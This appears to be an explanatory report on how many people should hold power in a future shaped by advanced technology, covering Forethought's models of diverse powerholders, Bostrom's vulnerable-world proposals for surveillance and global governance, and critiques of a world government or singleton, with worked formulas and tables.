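One bodhisattva and three rivals would achieve 25 per cent. If there is one destroyer, the value is zero. A world containing only easygoers also has a value of about zero, because nobody does anything valuable with the distant galaxies.

In the model, the bodhisattvas' values count as correct, meaning that the model's writer would endorse them on reflection. Someone who agreed with the rivals could swap the two labels.

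Forethought's destroyers are a wider group than Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. They include "locusts", who want to spread through space as fast as possible and might start a very wasteful race for resources. They also include people reckless enough to threaten vacuum decay to extort concessions. Some destroyers could therefore cause an existential catastrophe while leaving many people alive.

### Why more people first help and then hurt

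In one of Forethought's examples, 1 in 10,000 people are bodhisattvas and 1 in 10,000 are rivals. Suppose also that 1 in a million are destroyers. A single powerholder chosen at random is then almost certainly an easygoer, and each additional powerholder is another chance of getting a bodhisattva.

This benefit runs out once the group almost certainly contains a bodhisattva or a rival. Bodhisattvas can expect half of the distant resources. Adding people only brings their actual share closer to half, and each newcomer could still be a destroyer.

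| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Chance of no destroyer | Expected fraction of possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | practically 100% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 99% | 43% |
| 26,500 | 99.5% | 97% | 48% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 37% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

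The exact number matters little near the top. Anything from 10,000 to 100,000 people achieves nearly nine tenths of the best result or more.

### A formula for the best number

Forethought presents its results as graphs, but its rule implies a formula when the rates are fixed. The formula, tables and other calculations in this section are this report's, except where credited to Forethought.

Let s be the combined rate of bodhisattvas and rivals, and d the rate of destroyers. If both are small, N independent people include no bodhisattva or rival with probability of about e^(−sN), and no destroyer with probability of about e^(−dN). The expected value is therefore proportional to

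(1 − e^(−sN)) × e^(−dN)

It is highest when the gain from one more person exactly balances the loss:

s × e^(−sN) = d × (1 − e^(−sN))

Rearranging gives e^(sN) = 1 + s/d, so the best number is

N = ln(1 + s/d) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, s is 2 in 10,000 and d is 1 in a million, so s/d is 200. The logarithm of 201 is about 5.3, and dividing it by s gives about 26,500 people.

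The next table changes the destroyer rate a hundredfold in each direction.

| Destroyer rate | Best number of powerholders | Expected fraction of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 5,500 | 19% |
| 1 in a million | about 26,500 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 49,500 | 50% |

Destroyers become 10,000 times rarer from the top row to the bottom, but the best number rises only ninefold. It depends more on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are. If both were a hundred times rarer and destroyers stayed at 1 in a million, the best number would rise from 26,500 to about 550,000, because it would take far more people to find one bodhisattva.

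### Forethought's inputs and results

Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. The first is that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed strongly enough to doing the most good with most of their resources. Of those, 10 to 50 per cent reflect on their values in the right way, and of those, 1 to 100 per cent start from the right intuitions. The product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. Forethought finds it plausible that rivals are about as common, since they too care what happens in distant galaxies.

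Its "wild guess" for the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) and 1 in 100 million (10^-8), with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. When a rate is this uncertain, each tenfold increase in the number of people adds roughly the same amount of risk, until there are enough people to make a destroyer likely even at the lowest rate.

Forethought finds that without destroyers, adding people helps up to about a million and then makes little difference. With destroyers, it helps up to about 10,000 and then does harm. With bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000 each, averaging the simple formula over Forethought's whole range of destroyer rates gives a similar best number, about 18,000.

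The benefit of having more powerholders levels off sooner if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. If 1 in 100 people is a rival and 1 in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a few hundred powerholders would achieve almost all the expected value available, which is only about 1 per cent. Forethought thinks that if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few dedicated bodhisattvas add little.

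### Paying for what everyone values a little

Even in a world full of rivals, more powerholders could help if they share a weak preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

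More generally, if people value the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, N people with equal resources gain from such a deal only if N is at least 1/m. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, again with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. On that guess, a thousand people would have a 50% chance of being enough, and a million would always be enough.

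Everyone would still prefer the others to pay, so Forethought recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. It warns against millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. The best number of powerholders could therefore be far larger than the best number of governments.

Smaller deals can also compete with the large one. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each value national glory 80 per cent as much as copies of themselves, and pure pleasure 11 per cent as much. All ten would gain from jointly funding pleasure, since each would get 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, compared with 1 from funding copies of themselves. Forethought then adds a second person from each nation and says that everyone would now rather fund national glory with their compatriot. But by the same arithmetic, national glory would be worth 1.6 to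 each person and a deal among all twenty to fund pleasure would be worth 2.2, so they would prefer the smaller deals only if the larger one failed.

The benefit also depends on what people want. Many people today behave as if they spent a fixed share of their budget on each kind of good, whatever its price. If that continued, making shared goods cheaper wouldn't lead anyone to spend more on them. People could even share a preference for something cruel or worthless, and cooperation would then produce more of it.

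A lone dictator might also fund shared goods, through what Forethought calls evidential cooperation in large worlds. If vast numbers of agents elsewhere in the universe make decisions similarly to the dictator, the dictator's choice to fund a shared good is evidence that they will do the same. A dictator who cared about that evidence wouldn't need partners on Earth, but nobody knows whether a dictator would reason this way.

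### Arguing with equals

In the models so far, people's values develop separately. In practice, powerholders might improve one another's values by arguing about them. A dictator could end up surrounded by completely dependent people who dare not disagree, whereas a powerful equal can object more safely. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several different ones. The benefit disappears if powerholders avoid each other and talk only to flattering friends and AI systems.

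A larger group might also include someone who champions a rare value system with an insight that others would accept once they understood it. For example, most people might care mainly about conscious experience and overlook some other kind of good. But one person could probably find the same insight by having AI systems make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would be such a "superreflector", so this benefit runs out at about 10,000 people.

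### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Overall, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. It gives the risk of destroyers less weight than the benefits of having more powerholders because it thinks it "rather unlikely" that one person could destroy so much. It considers the most plausible case to be a destroyer working secretly in a distant part of space, but the other powerholders would probably foresee this and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

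If there is only a 10 per cent chance that one person could destroy the future, the best number in the example rises from 26,500 to about 38,000. Having too many powerholders also does much less harm. Even with billions of them, the expected value would be 45 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent at the best number. With a single powerholder, it would still be only 0.01 per cent. This difference supports Forethought's conclusion that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

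The case against a single powerholder looks so strong partly because the model assigns almost no value to a world of easygoers. Suppose instead that a pleasant civilisation confined to the Milky Way were worth half as much as a future that bodhisattvas and rivals share. If one person could certainly destroy everything, the best number of powerholders would still be about 23,000, but having only one would lose about half the value instead of nearly all of it. If the pleasant civilisation were more than about 99.5 per cent as good as the shared future, the smallest possible group would be best.

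A headcount also exaggerates the variety in a group whose members are alike. Ten thousand officials of one party might be no more varied in their motives than a hundred people chosen at random. The chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival would then be about 2 per cent instead of 86 per cent. Forethought considers this problem most serious when a small group seizes power together, such as employees of a single AI company, and less serious when power passes to everyone who owns capital.

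Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of power-holders is higher than its models imply, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that coups would bring bad rulers to power. The models also assume that value grows in proportion to resources. Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity of motives. This is less clear if only good things have diminishing returns, because each additional person willing to create something terrible would then matter more.

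All the rates remain guesses, and they have had little public scrutiny on the EA Forum, where Forethought reposted the article. The forum's *Forethought* page showed no comments on it in early September 2026, almost five months after the repost.

People who want power in very few hands could reject the assumption that a lone ruler is like a person picked at random. Some argue that someone with completely secure power and an honest AI adviser would usually become kinder over time. If that gave a lone ruler a 50 per cent chance of becoming a bodhisattva, the expected value would be 50 per cent, slightly better than the 48 per cent for 26,500 people picked at random. No ruler has ever had such secure power, so there is little historical evidence about how likely this change would be.

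## What a singleton would prevent and what it would risk

Ten thousand powerholders could run ten thousand rival states or all sit in the parliament of a singleton. A singleton could forbid a dangerous act everywhere because no government outside it could refuse, but this also means that nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

### Four routes to stability

Bostrom lists four ways to keep a vulnerable world from being devastated. They block different steps that lead to disaster and affect different kinds of diversity.

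| Route | What it acts on | Diversity it reduces | Diversity it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Finding a method | Knowledge and methods | Motives, location, vulnerability |
| Narrow the range of motives | Using it | Motives | Knowledge and methods, location, vulnerability |
| Police preventively | Stopping individuals | None directly | All four |
| Govern globally | Stopping states | Methods of government | Motives, location, vulnerability |

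A single state can take any of the first three routes within its borders, but people elsewhere can still find or use the method. A singleton could take all four routes everywhere.

Bostrom rejects a complete halt to invention, so the first route means banning particular lines of work. Such bans don't need a singleton if enough states agree to them.

### Why fewer would-be destroyers may not help much

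Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology that creates such a vulnerability will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastating civilisation could therefore take thousands of attackers or only one.

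Suppose the residual has 10,000 members, all able to attack. The number of attackers needed is between one and 10,000, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely.

| Size of the residual | Chance that it is large enough |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 | about 92% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 100 | 50% |

Halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk, which is within Bostrom's range. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual to a hundredth of its size. If a single attacker could end civilisation, the residual would have to fall to zero, and Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could achieve that.

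Changing motives helps more when few agents have the means. If only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new technology at first, employers can screen applicants while others prepare defences. Bostrom's "safe first strike" would also be much less alarming if the rival powers were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

Greater altruism helps less against damage that many people do for slight gains. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, this would prevent the disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent.

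### Watching everyone

The third route is to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police.

Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of global output if it cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

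Accuracy may be a harder problem than cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today. Suppose the software flags 99.9 per cent of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. It would flag about eight million innocent people and still miss eight plotters. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but if each plotter had a technology that could destroy the world, a single missed plotter could end civilisation.

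Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been ruined, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. In this example, the software flags a thousand innocent people for every plotter, so officers would have to clear most of them quickly without releasing the plotters.

A government might also learn of the danger too late to build the system. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, which might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes.

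He suggests "structured transparency" as one safeguard. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This would keep some separation of power inside a singleton, as long as the parties stayed independent.

Surveillance could reduce diversity of motives and knowledge over time, even though it needn't change what people want or where they live. Bostrom worries that people who feel permanently on the record might become "blandly conventional" and avoid saying anything provocative. Such people might never propose an unpopular idea that civilisation would turn out to need for its defence.

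### Governing states

Policing citizens doesn't restrain the governments that do the policing. Bostrom thinks this policing could even make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

An effective world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter anyone from rebuilding one. It could also compel states to police their citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate safeguards would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a country that refused such safeguards on grounds of privacy, even one that was otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

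Here the fourth route directly reduces diversity in methods of government. Countries can ordinarily learn from another country's unusual constitution, but when a weapon is easy enough to make, a country that can't stop people from making it endangers all the others.

Bostrom doubts that states would cooperate in time if they waited for a clear threat. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. Eliminating most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced that danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

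### How much a singleton would have to control

A singleton needn't regulate everything. It could even be a short code of law, provided all states act as one to enforce it. The line between one state and many can be blurred. Guive Assadi's example, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is the United States between 1781 and 1789, when only a loose confederation held it together.

Bostrom's argument supports only a narrow set of powers. A government would need to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, and to settle disputes between states that could otherwise devastate civilisation. It wouldn't need to make states cooperate on anything else. But the argument doesn't require the government to be legitimate. Bostrom says one superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would be satisfactory as far as his hypothesis goes.

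A singleton could therefore take away the freedom to destroy civilisation and leave people free to worship, trade and live as they like. How much freedom people would keep depends heavily on the technology. If a weapon needs a rare material, inspectors can watch a few mines and factories, but if anyone can make it in a kitchen, even a government with very limited aims has to monitor every home.

### Partial measures

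Anyone trying to reduce these dangers might start with smaller steps, and Bostrom suggests several:

- tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology
- checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories
- replacing private DNA synthesis machines with a service from a few closely monitored providers
- strengthening the international convention against biological weapons

These measures don't change most people's motives, knowledge or way of life, but each protects against only some possible threats, and perhaps only for a while.

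The International Atomic Energy Agency shows what a treaty on one technology can do without a world government. According to Assadi, it helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power but withholds aid from those it finds are seeking weapons. It can't use force against a country willing to go without its help.

Differential technological development is Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. It can help even if every possible invention will arrive eventually, because a vaccine does more good if it arrives before the pathogen. Bostrom warns that this can't solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction even for a technologically mature civilisation.

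Critics add that regulators may mistakenly delay protective research. For example, research on making vaccines more cheaply might also make pathogens easier to produce, so a ban could delay both. Companies with peaceful aims are also more likely to obey a ban than governments seeking weapons, so a broad ban could slow the safest work most.

Nielsen wants protection to be profitable, because markets supply too little of anything that benefits everybody. He discusses taxing companies for the harm their technologies do to others, including a possible "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. One difficulty is how to account for harm that hasn't happened yet.

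More ambitiously, he wants to align liberal values and institutions, including markets, with differential technological development. He suggests "provably beneficial surveillance" as one possible solution. To be provably beneficial, a system would have to let the people under surveillance verify what it does, not merely trust its operators.

Verification of that kind is hard. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program could mistake an object containing very little nuclear material for a real weapon. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about the code might have prevented this trick, but Assadi points out that people can still misinterpret what the proofs show.

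### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks the worst case for human freedom would be a global totalitarian state. Its elites would have no outside world to show them that people could live better. They couldn't borrow ideas from freer countries, but they wouldn't need to, since they could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

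Bostrom likewise calls a world government a possible "single point of failure". If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way.

A singleton risks a common-cause failure, in which one government's turn to tyranny affects everyone. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny in a given century. If ten states run that risk independently, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is one in ten billion. A single world government would still have a 10 per cent chance, and if the tyranny were permanent and bad enough, it would be an existential catastrophe even though nobody had destroyed anything. Real states influence one another, so the true gap is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller still before one government looked as safe as ten in this respect.

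Organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to decay with age, and Assadi reports Hanson's worry that a world government might "rot" in the same way without competitors to keep it efficient. This partly conflicts with Caplan's fear, because a government that decays may not stay in power forever. But if it collapsed, its former subjects might still know how to make the weapons it had kept from them.

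### Whether policing would create destroyers

Ćirković argues that if totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity, gradually tightening surveillance and policing could create more of the would-be destroyers they are meant to control. A government might respond with still more surveillance, which would radicalise more people.

How much this matters depends on how well the policing works. A system that stops half of all attackers achieves nothing if it also doubles their number, while one that stops 99 per cent would do more harm than good only if it multiplied their number by more than a hundred. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is oppressive but unreliable. Even a reliable system could leave behind more would-be attackers, and angrier ones, if it broke down.

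Nobody has measured this effect. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and doesn't rule out extreme surveillance if it turns out to be necessary.

Ćirković proposes, among other things, winning back people whom totalitarianism has radicalised. He hopes this would be easier than it sounds, because someone who hates a tyranny probably has some moral sense to appeal to. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even great success would reduce the risk only modestly, but Ćirković thinks it could still gain time.

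He also proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to how a good mechanic can know which groups of parts in a car are likely to fail without knowing every part.

The map could itself be dangerous, because a list of the worst possible technologies would help anyone looking for one. Its makers would face Szilard's dilemma over how much to explain. If they published only vague warnings, researchers would find it harder to tell which work to avoid.

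### Governments that want the weapons

Some critics argue that a world government would have strong reasons to look for dangerous technologies itself. To stay in power, it would want better weapons than anyone who might rebel, and it might suppress inventions that could protect people from those weapons. Bostrom's suggestion that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons is consistent with this worry.

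The critics also point out that governments have come closest to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A government that could overrule everyone might kill even more people.

This argument gives more reason to fear devastation than extinction. Rulers need subjects, so a method that kills everyone would be little use to them except as a threat. A singleton would have no foreign rival, which would remove one major reason for arms races. But its weapons could still cause an accident, or a faction could seize them in a civil war.

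The critics also argue that a government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily use it. Many states could tax pollution within their own borders but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the benefits go to organised groups while everyone shares the costs. A world government could have the same weakness, with fewer ways to correct it.

### The struggle to establish one

Bostrom's argument is about what an effective world government could do once it existed, but people would first have to survive its creation. Assadi considers two ways of creating one, by consent and by conquest, and expects a mixture of the two in practice.

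Conquest might become possible if one country's economy suddenly outgrew all the others. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95. Conquest might also follow if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, since it could then use its own weapons without fear of retaliation.

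Rivals who saw a singleton coming would have a reason to attack before the new power was ready, as in the "safe first strike" scenario. If the struggle had a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and the resulting singleton removed a risk of 1 per cent per century, the protection would take about three centuries to make up for the danger of creating the singleton.

Forming a singleton by consent is less violent, but it faces what Assadi calls a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed resources instead of fighting. The weaker country still has to worry that its rival will use those resources to demand more. States can sometimes reduce such fears by leaving money with a third party, which keeps it if they break their promises. But a world government could seize the money, so the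 states joining it would need some other guarantee, such as control over parts of its armed forces.

A singleton might also form without anyone deciding to create it. Hanson has suggested that national elites could merge into one global elite that gradually comes to act like a world government. Assadi points out that very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning. Such a gradual change might avoid a war, but people might not notice it in time to demand safeguards.

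### What competition could do to values

A multipolar world can lose much of what people care about even if nobody destroys it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen this for humanity.

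Assadi imagines something similar happening to digital minds. If people could copy and modify them freely, competition would favour the minds that worked hardest, and their goals could gradually change. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness if it didn't help them compete.

Competition looks weaker than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and Assadi thinks relaxing the rules would make their economies more competitive. He gives two reasons why competition may not stay this weak. Growth in wealth per person must end if resources are limited, and population could then grow until people had little to spare. Technology may also change more slowly, which would give competition time to eliminate every practice that puts people at a competitive disadvantage.

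Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If losing control is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. If each is one half, the result is 12.5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 21 per cent or less. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers. He wants to show how confident someone must be in at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

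### Avoiding it without a singleton

Two of Assadi's conditions would preserve a multipolar world. He cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as evidence that people can cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, they agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their first spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

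States are harder to watch than fishing boats, and they often hide their strength. Assadi thinks technology might help. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact about its forces without revealing the rest, and rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. But technology might also make deception easier, and he thinks we shouldn't be very confident either way.

A community with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life while farmers took over the mainland. Communities in space might one day be as secure, but until then some might have to give up present comforts to compete hard enough.

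Secure borders would also protect communities from many destroyers, so both main arguments for a singleton are weakest where defence is easy. They are strongest where attack is easy, but a fight to establish a singleton would also be most dangerous there. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among several powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

He also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Competition produced much of what people value today, but we have no reason to expect it to favour exactly what is good. If the best futures are far better than merely good ones, even a modest gap between what competition favours and what is good could mean losing most of the possible value.

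### One per cent of risk for 5 per cent of value

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives a numerical example of the trade-off. In the example, small terrorist groups can use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent. Together these changes would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times.

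Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid one. The change in expected value from creating the government is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where 0 marks the world without it and 1 the world with it. The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the change in the value of the future that survives. If a future without the government is worth 100, the gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the loss is 1 × 5 = 5. Creating the government lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95.

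The example is an objection to Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, a rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under Maxipok, people should choose the world government because only that probability counts. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

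MacAskill and Assadi expect different groups to divide up the future's resources and some to use them much better than others, so the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and the best achievable. Maxipok would be a better guide if nearly all possible futures were close to one of those extremes, because a permanent loss of 5 per cent would then hardly ever arise.

The conclusion against the world government also depends on the inputs. The next table shows the results of changing them one at a time and of combining two of the changes. The extra figures are illustrative.

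| What changes | Value without the government | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 95 |
| The 1% risk recurs for ten centuries, and the government removes it each time | about 90 | 95 |
| Competition erodes 10% of the value if there is no government | about 89 | 95 |
| The government has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing | 99 | 85.5 |
| Both competition and the risk of tyranny | about 89 | 85.5 |

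In the original example, the danger lasts one century but the loss is permanent. If the danger returned every century, the government would be the better choice after six centuries.

The loss would also be much smaller if people could dissolve the government once the danger had passed. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should expire unless their members renew them, and a world government could have a similar rule. But Forethought warns that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and prevent anyone from changing it. An expiry clause would protect people only if they could still enforce it against the government when it took effect.
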